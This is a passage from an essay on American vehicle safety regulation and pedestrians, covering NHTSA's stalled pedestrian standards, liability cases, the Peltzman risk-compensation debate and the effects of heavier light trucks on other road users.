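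Haddon left government in 1969 to lead IIHS, the insurers' research institute, before his agency had issued the exterior standard.

### From hood ornaments to soft bumpers

In 1971, NHTSA expected to finish a rule on exterior projections by the end of 1972. Research by the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory that year supported the idea, finding it "obvious" that designers should eliminate sharp objects with no function. But in 1972 the agency lost two cases in the federal appeals courts and had to rethink its whole programme of standards.

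The delay gave researchers time to study more than ornaments. In 1975, Hayes Ross and colleagues completed a study for NHTSA that combined crash reports, tests with dummies and computer models. They listed the vehicle's mass, its height, and its height relative to the pedestrian's among the most important causes of injury. Their summary did not mention ornaments. The finding on height has held up better than the one on mass, since extra mass barely changes how much a pedestrian's speed changes in a collision. The study also showed the limits of Haddon's proposal. Removing a spike from the hood would prevent some terrible wounds, but the pedestrian would still hit the bumper, the hood edge and whatever lay beneath the hood.

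NHTSA's 1978 plan included two pedestrian standards. The agency promised a draft rule on exterior projections by the end of the year. It also listed a more ambitious rule, covering hoods and bumpers, to make head impacts less severe, but classed it as "exploratory" and gave it no deadline. Neither made much progress. In September 1979, the agency announced a public meeting on projections, then published nothing further on that proposal.

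Industry influence alone does not explain this. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Jimmy Carter, was a longtime associate of Nader and a determined advocate of regulation. She later said she had chosen to concentrate on airbags and side-impact protection, and had sent the carmakers an unofficial letter asking them to deal with hood ornaments themselves. Pedestrians made up about a fifth of American road deaths in 1971, so an agency with few staff could expect to save more lives inside cars. That supports her choice, but it does not explain why the head-impact rule, which might have saved many more pedestrians than an ornament ban, had no timetable.

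On January 22, 1981, two days after Ronald Reagan became president, NHTSA published in the Federal Register its first proposal for a pedestrian impact standard that covered more than sharp projections. It would have required softer bumpers to reduce leg injuries. NHTSA left the deadlier head and upper-body injuries for a later rule, though it acknowledged "vast amounts of data from numerous tests and studies" on the subject.

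The new administration abandoned more than a dozen pending vehicle standards that year. The pedestrian bumper proposal was not among them, but NHTSA let it stall while other work continued. Two weeks before the bumper proposal, the agency had proposed a third brake light, mounted high on the back of the car, and it issued that rule in 1983. In 1988 it announced another three to five years of research on pedestrian impacts.

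NHTSA formally ended the bumper rulemaking in April 1991 because, it said, large steel sedans had given way to lighter cars with lower fronts, which it considered much less dangerous to pedestrians. It compared a 1978 Pontiac LeMans with a 1984 Mazda 626 to illustrate the change. The agency concluded that a leg-injury rule would now have little effect, but said that it was still considering a standard for the upper body and that research was continuing.

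This reasoning had some merit for passenger cars, but NHTSA did not discuss light trucks, the regulatory class that includes pickups, vans and most SUVs. Light trucks had grown from 15% of the market in 1971 to 31% in 1988, and a year before the decision Ford had launched the Explorer, which made SUVs popular with families. In its 1978 plan, the agency had noted an "enormous increase" in light-truck use in the paragraph just before its discussion of pedestrians. By 1991, therefore, it had reason to doubt that vehicle fronts would keep getting lower.

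NHTSA rescinded Standard 211 in 1996 after concluding that it had made no difference to safety. The agency did not propose another pedestrian impact standard until 2024. In a 2015 report for NHTSA, Charles Kahane estimated that vehicle technologies associated with the federal standards had saved more than 600,000 occupants of cars and light trucks between 1960 and 2012, but fewer than 3,000 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists combined.

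### Whether people outside the car could sue

Lawsuits could also make carmakers pay part of the safety externality. In the early twentieth century, however, the rule of privity of contract limited these suits. Under this rule, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to the person who had bought directly from it.

New York's highest court set that rule aside in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in an opinion by Benjamin Cardozo. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled and the car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. Cardozo pointed out that Buick's argument would have given it a duty to protect only the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car. He held that a maker had to take care "irrespective of contract" if its product was likely to endanger life when carelessly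 made and it knew that people other than the buyer would use it.

MacPherson was a customer, and a badly made part caused the accident that injured him. The decision did not settle whether a company owed anything to a stranger hurt by a car that worked as intended. Courts did not establish liability for negligent design alone until 1954, in a case about a bus. Nader's law review article *Automobile Design* described the "steady decline" of legal obstacles to such claims, but strangers injured by the outside of a car had little success at first.

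The first of the two main cases was *Hatch v. Ford Motor Company*. In June 1955, six-year-old Charles Hatch was walking along a California street with no sidewalk when he collided with a parked Ford. Its pointed ornament, nearly ten inches long, destroyed his left eye. His lawyers argued that Ford should have foreseen such an injury. In 1958, the court ruled that a carmaker had no duty to make a parked car safe to collide with. Justice Nourse wrote that if carmakers had this duty, people could sue over injuries from a broken headlight lens or a radio antenna, and juries would decide after each accident how manufacturers should have designed their cars.

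The Hatch family also relied on California's 1939 law against projecting radiator ornaments. The judges said legislators had meant to protect people hit by a moving car, not someone who walked into a stationary one. They also found that the family had not properly alleged a violation, because it had described the ornament as "over" the radiator rather than on top of it. They declined to decide whether Ford owed a duty to people struck by a moving car.

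Five years later, Judge Ingraham followed this reasoning in the Houston case, *Kahn v. Chrysler Corporation* (1963). David Kahn, aged seven, had ridden his bicycle into the back of a parked 1957 Dodge, and his temple struck the left fin. Ingraham dismissed the claim without a trial, holding that Chrysler did not have to anticipate every way people might hurt themselves by falling against a car. Like the jaywalking laws, the ruling made people outside the car responsible for avoiding it.

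The law changed first for vehicle occupants. In 1966, a federal appeals court in *Evans v. General Motors* rejected a claim over a car frame that collapsed in a side impact, because collisions were not part of a car's intended purpose. The court noted that manufacturers also knew people might drive cars into water, but nobody had suggested that they should fit pontoons. A different appeals court took the opposite view in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (Gibson, 1968). Erling Larsen had been driving a Corvair when a head-on crash drove the steering shaft back into his head. Judge Gibson reasoned that collisions were "statistically inevitable". His ruling brought DeHaven's idea into negligence law by requiring the company to take reasonable care to limit injuries in the so-called second collision, when the occupant struck the interior.

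Once judges accepted that crashes were foreseeable, protecting only the occupants was hard to justify. In May 1967, Susan Passwaters was a passenger on a motorcycle in Iowa when a passing 1964 Buick touched its handlebar. Her lawyers argued that the contact had thrown her leg into the rear wheel well, where two ornamental blades stuck out three inches from the hubcap. At 40 mph the blades turned more than nine times a second. Her lower leg was almost severed, but the trial judge ended the case in General Motors' favour.

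In *Passwaters v. General Motors Corporation* (1972), Judge Lay ordered a new trial and held that carmakers had to avoid designs that would foreseeably cause or worsen serious injuries to other road users. He also allowed a claim in strict liability, under which the victim of a defective product need not prove that its maker was careless. On this point he adopted the California Supreme Court's reasoning that bystanders deserve more protection than buyers, if the two are treated differently, because they cannot inspect the product or choose a reputable maker as buyers can.

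Even the rule about parked cars began to weaken. In *Green v. Volkswagen of America, Inc.* (Edwards, 1973), an 11-year-old girl had lost a finger in a sharp-edged air vent while running past a parked Volkswagen bus. Judge Edwards and one colleague held that, under Michigan law, a jury should decide whether the company could have foreseen the injury. The third judge dissented, relying partly on the Hatch and Kahn decisions.

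The clearest legal victory for someone outside a car came in Washington, D.C. In 1970, a 1968 Mercury station wagon turned left across the path of George Knippen's motorbike. A pointed metal divider that extended four inches behind the turn signal's smooth plastic cover tore away much of the muscle in his lower leg. A jury found that the driver had caused the collision and that Ford's negligent design had made the injury worse. The trial court entered judgment for $300,000 and ordered Ford to pay $250,000 of it.

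In *Knippen v. Ford Motor Company*, Judge Tamm (1976) upheld the award on appeal. Ford relied on Hatch and Kahn, whose continuing validity Tamm called "dubious". He reasoned that a buyer could not see the metal point and would probably not have refused the car because of it, whereas Ford's engineers had to know it was there. They could have used safer materials that cost less.

Knippen's case was much easier to make than a claim against the general shape of a car, because he could identify one unnecessary hazard and a cheaper substitute. A pedestrian who hit a tall, hard hood would have to show that the whole front was unreasonably dangerous, even if most competing vehicles had similar fronts. In *Larsen*, Gibson had tied the manufacturer's duty to the "state of the art", and in *Knippen*, Tamm emphasised that companies had to eliminate only unreasonable risks. When people later sued SUV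 makers over the danger posed by the vehicles' size and design, the courts rejected the claims.

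## Do protected drivers endanger others? The debate since 1975

The standards that followed the 1966 Act gave American drivers protection that many had declined to buy. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risks. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the main conclusion of his paper, "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation", that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman thought the standards had saved some people in cars but caused more pedestrian deaths. If he was right, the standards caused a risk transfer from car occupants to pedestrians. They were only an unequal benefit, leaving pedestrians no worse off, if drivers carried on as before.

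The paper soon drew attention outside economics. Business Week published an article in June 1975 that concentrated on Peltzman's work, according to *Spotlight* (1976), Reason's profile of him.

### How protection lowers the price of speed

In Peltzman's model, a driver wants a trip to be both quick and safe, but has to give up some safety to save time. Peltzman called the choice "driving intensity", which includes speed, following distance and anything else that saves time at some risk.

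A simplified version needs only three quantities. Let B(s) be the value to the driver of travelling at speed s, p(s) the chance of a crash at that speed, and L the driver's loss if a crash happens. The driver chooses the speed that makes B(s) − p(s) × L as large as possible. At that speed, the benefit of going slightly faster equals the extra expected loss:

B′(s) = p′(s) × L

A seat belt reduces L, so the right-hand side falls and the driver gains by speeding up until the two sides are equal again. Drivers' own expected loss, p × L, may rise or fall, because crashes are now more likely but less harmful to them. The belt doesn't reduce a pedestrian's injuries, so any increase in p makes the pedestrian worse off.

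The model predicts the direction of the response but not its size. A belt doesn't reduce the repair bill, the fine or the higher insurance premium that may follow a crash. If drivers care a lot about those costs, a large cut in their risk of death will change L only slightly, and they will hardly speed up.

### Peltzman's projection

Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists what the standards that Peltzman studied required: seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, padded instrument panels and dual braking systems. Engineering studies implied that annual deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. About 55,000 people died on American roads in 1972, so the devices should have been saving roughly 11,000 lives a year.

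To test this, Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without the standards. Using annual figures for 1947 to 1965, he related death rates to income, the cost of accidents, alcohol consumption, driving speeds, the proportion of young people and a time trend. He used these relationships to project death rates after 1965. If the engineers were right, actual deaths should have been about a sixth below the projection, but they were close to it. Fewer car occupants died than projected, but more pedestrians did, and there were more nonfatal accidents.

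Peltzman also compared states with one another. He drew a milder conclusion about driver behaviour than about deaths. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), a monograph for the American Enterprise Institute, he called the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

### The replies

Peltzman's result depends on his projection of how many people would have died without the standards. If it was a sixth too low, the standards could have saved every life the engineers claimed, and the comparison would still have shown no saving. The years before 1966 were also hard to project from. Deaths per 100 million miles had fallen from nearly 9 in 1947 to about 5 in 1961, then risen to about 5.5 by 1966. A model that continues the long decline predicts fewer deaths in 1972, so regulation appears to have saved few lives. Giving more weight to the recent rise increases both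 the predicted deaths and the apparent saving.

Nineteen annual figures are too few to settle the matter, especially when several influences rose together. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, Joksch (1976) rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. He also found that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. The comparison between states was inconsistent with the projection on important factors, and Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual involvement in accidents.

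Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman's death rates grouped road users. The number of registered motorcycles roughly doubled between 1965 and 1970, so more motorcyclists would have died even if car drivers had not changed their behavior. Counting motorcyclists among the people outside cars makes those additional deaths look like a response to regulation. Most of the early standards for protecting occupants did not apply to trucks, so grouping truck occupants with car occupants makes any benefit look smaller. When Robertson allowed for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and removed measures he considered distorting, regulation appeared to have reduced deaths, with no effect on pedestrians.

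Researchers can avoid projecting a trend by comparing regulated and unregulated cars on the road in the same year. If Peltzman was right, the regulated cars should hit more pedestrians per mile. Robertson found no evidence that people drove regulated cars more riskily. But those cars were also newer, and people drive new cars differently. Leonard Evans's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991) cites an analysis of cars involved in crashes, in which seven-year-old cars were about 30% less likely than new ones to have been struck from behind. Evans, a researcher at General Motors, thought this was probably because newer cars had better brakes and their drivers braked harder.

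*Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (Graham and Garber, 1984) showed that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model could overturn his result. Its analysis suggested that safety standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found that changes in driver behavior offset little or none of the safety gains.

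Some of the claims for regulation were also too strong. Evans later wrote on his website that two much-cited studies, one of them by Robertson, had analysed the same data. One found "absurdly high benefits" and the other found none.

Peltzman has conceded much of the statistical argument. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the research "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He still defends the theory and says the continuing debate is about how large the response is in specific cases.

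### No offset, partial offset and full offset

Evans expressed the size of the response as a single number, f:

actual safety gain = (1 + f) × gain expected if nobody changes behaviour

If f is 0, drivers do not respond. At −0.4 their response cancels 40% of the gain, and at −1 it cancels all of it. Below −1, the safety measure makes things worse.

Suppose 1,000 people die on a country's roads each year, 800 in cars and 200 outside them. A new seat belt reduces a car occupant's risk of dying in a given crash by 25%. Assume that if drivers then take more risks, all kinds of crashes increase in equal proportion.

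| Drivers' response | Increase in crashes | Deaths in cars | Deaths outside cars | All deaths | f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No offset | 0% | 600 | 200 | 800 | 0 |
| Partial offset | 10% | 660 | 220 | 880 | −0.4 |
| Full offset | 25% | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | −1 |
| Drivers return to their old risk of death | 33% | 800 | 267 | 1,067 | −1.3 |

With a partial offset, the belt saves 120 lives overall, but 20 more people die outside cars. Those 20 deaths are a safety externality, and a government that looked only at the total would miss them. With a full offset, the total doesn't change, but fewer people die in cars and more die outside them, which is the pattern Peltzman reported.

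The example also shows why a partial offset is hard to detect. Chance alone typically moves an annual count of 200 deaths by about 14 in either direction, so a rise of 20 in one year would not be surprising even if nobody drove differently.

### Britain's seat-belt law

On January 31, 1983, Britain made seat belts compulsory for drivers and front-seat passengers, and the proportion wearing them rose from about 40% to more than 90%. A change this large and sudden makes it easier to detect whether drivers responded by driving less carefully. *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation* estimated that the law prevented around 7,000 deaths and serious injuries in its first year, including about 500 deaths. It found no convincing evidence that drivers had become more dangerous to others.

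According to Hansard (1985), the transport minister Lynda Chalker also asked two independent statisticians, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, to assess the seat belt law's effects on all road users, including cyclists and pedestrians. In *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, Harvey and Durbin (1986) analysed monthly figures with a model that separates any sudden shift when the law began from seasonal patterns and a gradually changing trend. Unlike Peltzman's projection, the model did not assume that the old trend would continue unchanged.

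*Trial Goes Full Circle*, in Commercial Motor, quotes findings that the number of car drivers killed or seriously injured fell by 23%. The number fell by 0.5% for pedestrians and rose by 5% for cyclists and 3% for rear-seat passengers, who did not have to wear belts. None of the changes for these last three groups was statistically significant.

The figures for deaths alone looked more worrying. Harvey and Durbin found that deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians, 13% among cyclists and 27% among rear-seat passengers. Roughly 1,900 pedestrians and 300 cyclists were dying each year, so if the law caused the whole increase, it killed about 190 more of them annually. Even then, the law would have saved many more people in the front seats than it killed outside the car.

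The law may not have caused all of these deaths. More dangerous driving should also have seriously injured more pedestrians, but the combined figure for deaths and serious injuries hardly changed. For the law to explain all the deaths, drivers would have had to hit about as many pedestrians as before, but harder. The official report that included Durbin and Harvey's findings also noted significant increases involving heavy goods vehicles, which it could not readily link to the belt law. In 1983, police also began using breath-testing machines to gather evidence against drunk drivers, which complicates any comparison of deaths before and after the law.

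The geographer John Adams has long argued that the law failed. In *Seat belts*, he plots road deaths excluding motorcyclists and finds that a long decline stopped in 1983. Deaths then rose slightly and did not fall below the 1983 level until 1991. But a graph of annual totals cannot separate the law's effect from those of other changes, including Britain's recovery from a recession. Evans cites an American rule of thumb that the annual percentage change in road deaths is about two-thirds of the change in industrial production. If anything similar held in Britain, deaths would have tended to rise in those years with or without the law.

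### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim than Peltzman's. Under his theory of risk homeostasis, drivers have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it, as a thermostat restores a room's temperature. Drivers in Peltzman's theory have no such target, so they can use part of a new protection to drive faster and keep the rest as added safety. If drivers instead aim for a constant risk of their own death, a seat belt will increase total deaths, as in the last row of the example. Under Wilde's theory, only a change in the level of risk people accept would make a lasting difference.

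The evidence against a constant level of risk is strong. Evans reports that the death rate per mile on some American rural roads was more than nine times the rate on urban Interstates. Wilde's theory concerns risk per hour, so drivers on the safer roads could in principle face the same risk by going faster. But even if Interstate traffic moved twice as fast, the rural roads would still be more than four times as dangerous per hour. The national death rate per mile also fell by more than 90% between 1921 and 1988.

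Supporters can reply that drivers keep their perceived risk constant, whatever the actual risk. Evans accepts this is possible, but nobody has found a reliable way to measure perceived risk separately from behaviour. In that form, the theory no longer predicts how many people will die.

### Brakes, tires and other changes that drivers notice

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can keep steering and usually stops in a shorter distance. One analysis of German crashes predicted that fitting them to every car would prevent 10 to 15% of severe crashes. Researchers in Munich tested the brakes by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without them. Random assignment mattered because drivers who choose to buy a safety feature may already drive differently from those who don't.

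According to Evans, the taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, but no fewer overall. Their drivers seemed to become less careful on snow and ice. The additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans concluded that the brakes had probably reduced harm, though by less than expected. These results do not show whether pedestrians fared better or worse.

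Other experiments directly measured how drivers respond to added safety. Evans and a colleague asked drivers to pull out in front of an oncoming car, sometimes with their own car's acceleration restricted. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, but they gave up 0.37 seconds of it, about three-quarters, by accepting smaller gaps. In icy conditions, Swedish drivers with studded tires similarly used some of their extra grip to corner faster than drivers without studs, but they still kept a larger margin before they would skid.

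Evans concluded that drivers respond most to changes they can feel, such as better brakes or grip. He found no measurable response to changes they cannot see, such as beams inside the doors. This counts against Peltzman's explanation, because drivers could hardly notice a collapsible steering column or a stronger windshield. Drivers notice the seat belts they wear, but belts affect only what happens in a crash, which most drivers rarely experience. From crash data, observations on the road and a test-track experiment, Evans estimated f for compulsory belts at between −0.1 and 0.2. A value of −0.1 means that drivers lose a tenth of the benefit, while 0.2 means that fastening a belt makes them more careful.

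Brakes also differ from belts in that they can keep a car from hitting a pedestrian. Pedestrians therefore still gain from better brakes if drivers offset only part of the improvement by taking more risks. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so any increase in risky driving leaves pedestrians worse off.

The same applies to driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Maheshri, Winston and a colleague as credible evidence that these features reduce accidents and deaths. The study compared otherwise identical cars whose trim levels received the features at different times. Because it tracked how often accidents occurred, its results include the effects of any extra risks that drivers took. The 2026 paper also cites Maheshri and Winston's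 earlier finding that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. The airbag result fits poorly with Evans's view that drivers do not respond to features that only limit injury.

### American seat-belt laws

Between 1984 and the mid-1990s, every American state except New Hampshire began requiring adults to wear seat belts. The states acted in different years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, analyzed records of belt use and traffic deaths from 1983 to 1997. They examined deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists separately, because a belt could affect these people only by changing how others drove.

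A simple comparison of states is misleading, since people are more likely to wear belts where driving is dangerous. In Cohen and Einav's data, states with higher belt use at first appeared to have more occupant deaths, but the relationship reversed once they allowed for permanent differences between states. When they looked only at changes in belt use caused by the laws, the estimated benefit almost doubled, to about 136 lives saved a year nationwide for each additional percentage point of belt use. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths outside cars.

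Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis, extended it to 2019, and used newer statistical methods that allow a law's effect to vary between states and over time. Primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The estimated effect of weaker laws, under which police needed another reason to stop the car, depended on the method.

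Most of Cohen and Einav's estimates for deaths outside cars were close to zero but imprecise. For a primary law over the whole period, the main estimate was a fall of about 4%, with a 95% range from a fall of roughly 20% to a rise of 13%. But when they measured proportional changes in death rates, primary laws were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars, although this became statistically insignificant in the longer data. Giving more weight to populous states also produced significant increases in several versions of the analysis, mainly where a state had strengthened an existing law. A modest rise in deaths outside cars therefore remains possible.

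### The size of the offset and who bears it

Maheshri and Winston think the behavioural response is larger than most safety researchers accept. Studies of crashes find that seat belts prevent 40 to 60% of deaths, but studies of whole states put the reduction nearer 10%. They argue that crash studies miss the extra crashes belted drivers cause and the differences between people who wear belts and people who don't.

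The criticism of crash data is sound, but the two percentages measure different things. The higher figure is the benefit to a person who puts on a belt. The lower one largely reflects the effect of laws that persuaded only some people to wear belts, or of a 1% increase in belt use. Cohen and Einav's results imply that universal belt use would reduce occupant deaths by between a fifth and a quarter compared with no belt use. That is about half the reduction the crash studies suggest, but riskier driving isn't necessarily the reason. The people most likely to crash are often the last to start wearing belts, so a law can increase belt use without reaching many of them.

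Maheshri and Winston also note that total road deaths fell by only about 2% from 2000 to 2023, even though seat belt use rose from roughly 70% to 92%. But the total includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, who don't wear seat belts. By NHTSA's count, deaths among passenger vehicle occupants fell by more than a fifth between 2000 and 2020.

Seat belts are very unlikely to cause as many deaths outside vehicles as they prevent inside them. During the period Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 people outside vehicles died each year. If primary laws everywhere had reduced occupant deaths by 7%, they would have saved about 2,450 people a year. To cancel that gain, deaths outside vehicles would have had to rise by almost half, far more than any of these studies of American laws found. A 10% rise is harder to rule out. It would have meant about 500 more deaths a year,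 leaving a net saving of nearly 2,000 lives, but seat belts would not have protected the pedestrians and cyclists among those 500.

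## Heavier vehicles and the people in smaller cars, 1975 to 2025

American buyers were replacing cars with pickups, vans and SUVs while economists argued over whether seat belts made drivers careless. Yearly production of these light trucks rose from about 2 million in 1980 to 7 million in 1998, and by 2020 they made up nearly three in four new vehicles sold. Light trucks can endanger people in cars even when driven carefully, because a vehicle's weight, height and stiffness all affect what happens to the car it hits.

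### Why carmakers turned to light trucks

Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. Each company's new cars had to meet a minimum average fuel economy, and its light trucks had to meet a separate, lower one. *The Effect of Fuel Economy Standards on Vehicle Weight Dispersion* (Bento, Gillingham and Roth, 2017) describes how carmakers could take advantage of this difference. The car standard reached 27.5 miles per gallon by 1990, while the light-truck standard had risen only to 20.7 by 1996, and both stayed there until at least 2005. Pickups rated at more than 8,500 pounds fully loaded were exempt.

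A large station wagon that got 20 miles per gallon fell 7.5 miles per gallon short of the standard for cars. The company that sold it had to balance it with sales of more efficient cars or pay a fine of $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon by which its whole fleet fell short. A similar vehicle built on a truck chassis fell only 0.7 short of the standard for trucks.

Safety regulators also separated light trucks from cars. Saylor notes in *The Road to Transportation Justice* that NHTSA puts a vehicle in a different class from passenger cars if it has a truck chassis or special features for occasional off-road driving. An SUV could fall into this class even if its owner used it only as a family car. The federal bumper standard applied only to passenger cars. It tested bumpers between 16 and 20 inches (41 to 51 cm) above the ground, so cars' bumpers roughly lined up with one another, but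 carmakers could mount a light truck's frame higher.

Tax law also favored American-made light trucks. Congress left light trucks out of its 1978 tax on cars with poor fuel economy, and a 25% tariff on imported trucks protected American manufacturers from foreign pickups.

These rules made light trucks attractive to build, but they don't explain all of the growth in vehicle weight. Gasoline prices fell in the late 1980s, and ordinary cars also grew heavier. The Honda Civic gained 457 pounds between 1989 and 2005. According to Anderson and Auffhammer, the average new vehicle weighed 4,060 pounds in 1975 and 3,228 in 1980, then returned to its 1975 weight by 2005.

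### Over the door sill

In a collision, the heavier vehicle changes speed less than the lighter one, so its occupants are better protected. Stiffness also matters, because the two vehicles push on each other with equal force and the softer one crushes further. If a truck's front were twice as stiff as a car's and both behaved like simple springs, the car would crush twice as far as the truck and absorb two-thirds of the energy. Once a car's crumple zone is fully crushed, its cabin begins to collapse.

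Crash tests against a rigid barrier can encourage carmakers to build stiff fronts. At the same speed, a vehicle with twice the mass has twice the energy to absorb. If its front is the same length as the lighter vehicle's, it needs about twice the average crushing force to stop before the cabin deforms. A heavy truck can therefore score well for occupant protection even if its front is too stiff for the cars it will collide with.

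A truck's height matters most when it hits the side of a car. The strongest part of a car's side is the door sill, a reinforced beam under the doors. The front of another car is low enough to press partly against the sill and shove the whole car sideways. A high truck frame can pass over the sill and drive the door into the occupant's chest or head, with only a few inches of space to absorb the impact.

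According to Saylor, NHTSA administrator Jeffrey Runge told the Senate in February 2003 that a car's occupants were 6.2 times as likely to die as a pickup's when the two vehicles collided head-on, and 26 times as likely when the pickup hit the car's side. The second ratio exaggerates the effect of the pickup's design, because people in a car hit from the side are at a disadvantage even when the other vehicle is also a car.

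### Michelle White's arms-race study

White's paper *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, first issued as a working paper in 2002, used a national sample of police-reported crashes from 1995 to 1999, including about 131,000 two-vehicle crashes involving a car. White compared cars that collided with light trucks to cars that collided with other cars, and allowed for speeding, seat-belt use, drivers' ages, weather and road type to isolate the effect of vehicle type.

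White then calculated what would happen if cars replaced all the pickups and vans, counting SUVs separately. Each year there would be 3,695 fewer crashes that killed people in cars or SUVs, pedestrians or cyclists, and 1,435 more that killed the former truck occupants, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, the version published in 2004, gives a ratio of at least 4.3 fatal crashes involving others for each one that the occupants of large vehicles avoided. Both ratios are based on the number of fatal crashes rather than the number of deaths.

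Some of the working paper's figures are unreliable. It put the ratio for SUVs at 0.44, which would mean that they prevented more fatal crashes than they caused. But that calculation was based on about 4.2 million crashes a year involving SUVs, whereas a footnote in the same paper gives 580,000. With the footnote's figure, the ratio is about 3.5.

White's tables imply that replacing all SUVs, pickups and vans with cars would have prevented about 2,800 pedestrian and cyclist deaths a year, which also looks too high. These larger vehicles made up about a quarter of those that hit pedestrians and cyclists in White's data, and the people they hit were about twice as likely to die as those hit by cars. Replacing them should therefore have prevented about a fifth of all pedestrian and cyclist deaths, or roughly 1,100 a year.

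The published version estimated that for every million light trucks that replace cars, between 34 and 93 more people outside the trucks die each year. Applied to the 74 million SUVs, pickups and vans on the road in 1999, the lower figure gives about 2,500 deaths a year. The Cato Institute's *Truth About Light Trucks* quotes a similar NHTSA estimate from 1998, up to 2,000 deaths a year, but disputes that light trucks made the roads more dangerous overall. The economists Douglas Coate and James VanderHoff had found fewer deaths where light trucks were more common, using statewide figures from the 1990s. White replied that airbags and seat-belt laws were spreading during the same years, so lives saved by those changes could be wrongly attributed to light trucks in statewide totals.

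White had no data on vehicle weight and so could not separate it from height and stiffness.

### Being hit by an extra 1,000 pounds

Anderson and Auffhammer could make that separation because they used vehicle identification numbers to look up the weight of each vehicle in their crash records. They estimated how the chance of a death in one vehicle changed with the weight of the other, controlling for the first vehicle's weight, the drivers, the road and the city. Making the other vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the chance by 47%, from roughly 2 deaths per 1,000 collisions.

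People who buy heavy vehicles may drive differently from people who buy light ones. Greene and Keller, in *A Dissent on Safety Issues*, had warned that drivers' ages vary with vehicle weight, making the effects of drivers and vehicles hard to separate. Anderson and Auffhammer tested for this in three ways:

- If heavy vehicles simply attracted aggressive drivers, crashes between two equally heavy vehicles should have been especially deadly. They weren't.
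- When a carmaker redesigned a model and made it heavier, its buyers probably changed little. Comparing versions of the same model gave an increase of 58% per 1,000 pounds.
- Passengers add weight to a vehicle without changing its design. Using the number of people in the other vehicle, at 164 pounds per extra occupant, gave an increase of 46%.

Each of the three tests has weaknesses. For example, a driver with passengers may behave differently from one travelling alone. But the tests rely on different comparisons, and their results agree closely enough to make weight the most likely cause.

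At equal weight, a light truck raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle by a further 40% compared with a car, probably because it is taller and stiffer. This figure is less certain because the economists did not test whether differences between drivers affected it. Their crash data also ended in 2005, before carmakers had finished redesigning the fronts of light trucks.

In the published paper, Anderson and Auffhammer put the total cost to other people at $136 billion a year. Most of this does not come from recent growth in vehicle weight. In their earlier working paper, they estimated a total of $151 billion by comparing every vehicle with an 1,850-pound minicar and adding the cost of all pedestrian and motorcyclist deaths, including those that minicars would have caused. Weight gained since 1989 accounted for $38 billion of that total.

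### The spread of weights and the average

White used an imaginary town to show why a mixed fleet can be more dangerous than a uniform one. The town has ten two-vehicle crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if one is light and the other heavy. With only light vehicles, the yearly cost is $150. It rises to $190 when 40% of vehicles are heavy, then falls to $100 when all of them are. If crashes between two heavy vehicles are no safer than crashes between two light ones, as Anderson and Auffhammer found, the yearly cost is $150 whether all vehicles are light or all are heavy, and it peaks at $200 with an even mix.

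Critics of the CAFE fuel-economy standards had long argued that they killed people by making cars lighter. Bento and colleagues tested this with vehicle specifications from 1954 to 2005 and 17 million crashes in 13 states. They estimated that each additional mile per gallon in the standard took about 52 pounds off a fairly light American car and about 30 off heavier ones. The standards therefore lowered the average weight of American cars but widened the weight gap between lighter and heavier cars across much of the range.

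In the economists' simulation, CAFE saved between 171 and 439 lives a year on balance. A wider spread of vehicle weights led to more deaths, while a lower average weight led to fewer. When the economists counted only American manufacturers, the lower average prevented more deaths than the wider spread caused. When they included Asian manufacturers, which had responded by making their lightest cars heavier, most of the benefit came from a narrower spread.

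The simulation held the number and type of crashes constant and excluded pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so it left out any harm that CAFE caused by encouraging companies to replace cars with trucks. Jacobsen (2013), in *Fuel Economy and Safety*, allowed for changes in the mix of vehicle types. He estimated that the separate standards for cars and trucks imposed a safety cost of 33 cents per gallon of gasoline saved, and that either of two alternative designs would remove it. Anderson and Auffhammer describe an earlier version of this work, in which the harm disappeared if cars and trucks shared one standard or if the standard depended on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its wheels. In the following years, CAFE moved to footprint-based targets but kept separate schedules for cars and trucks.

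### The 2003 agreement on compatibility

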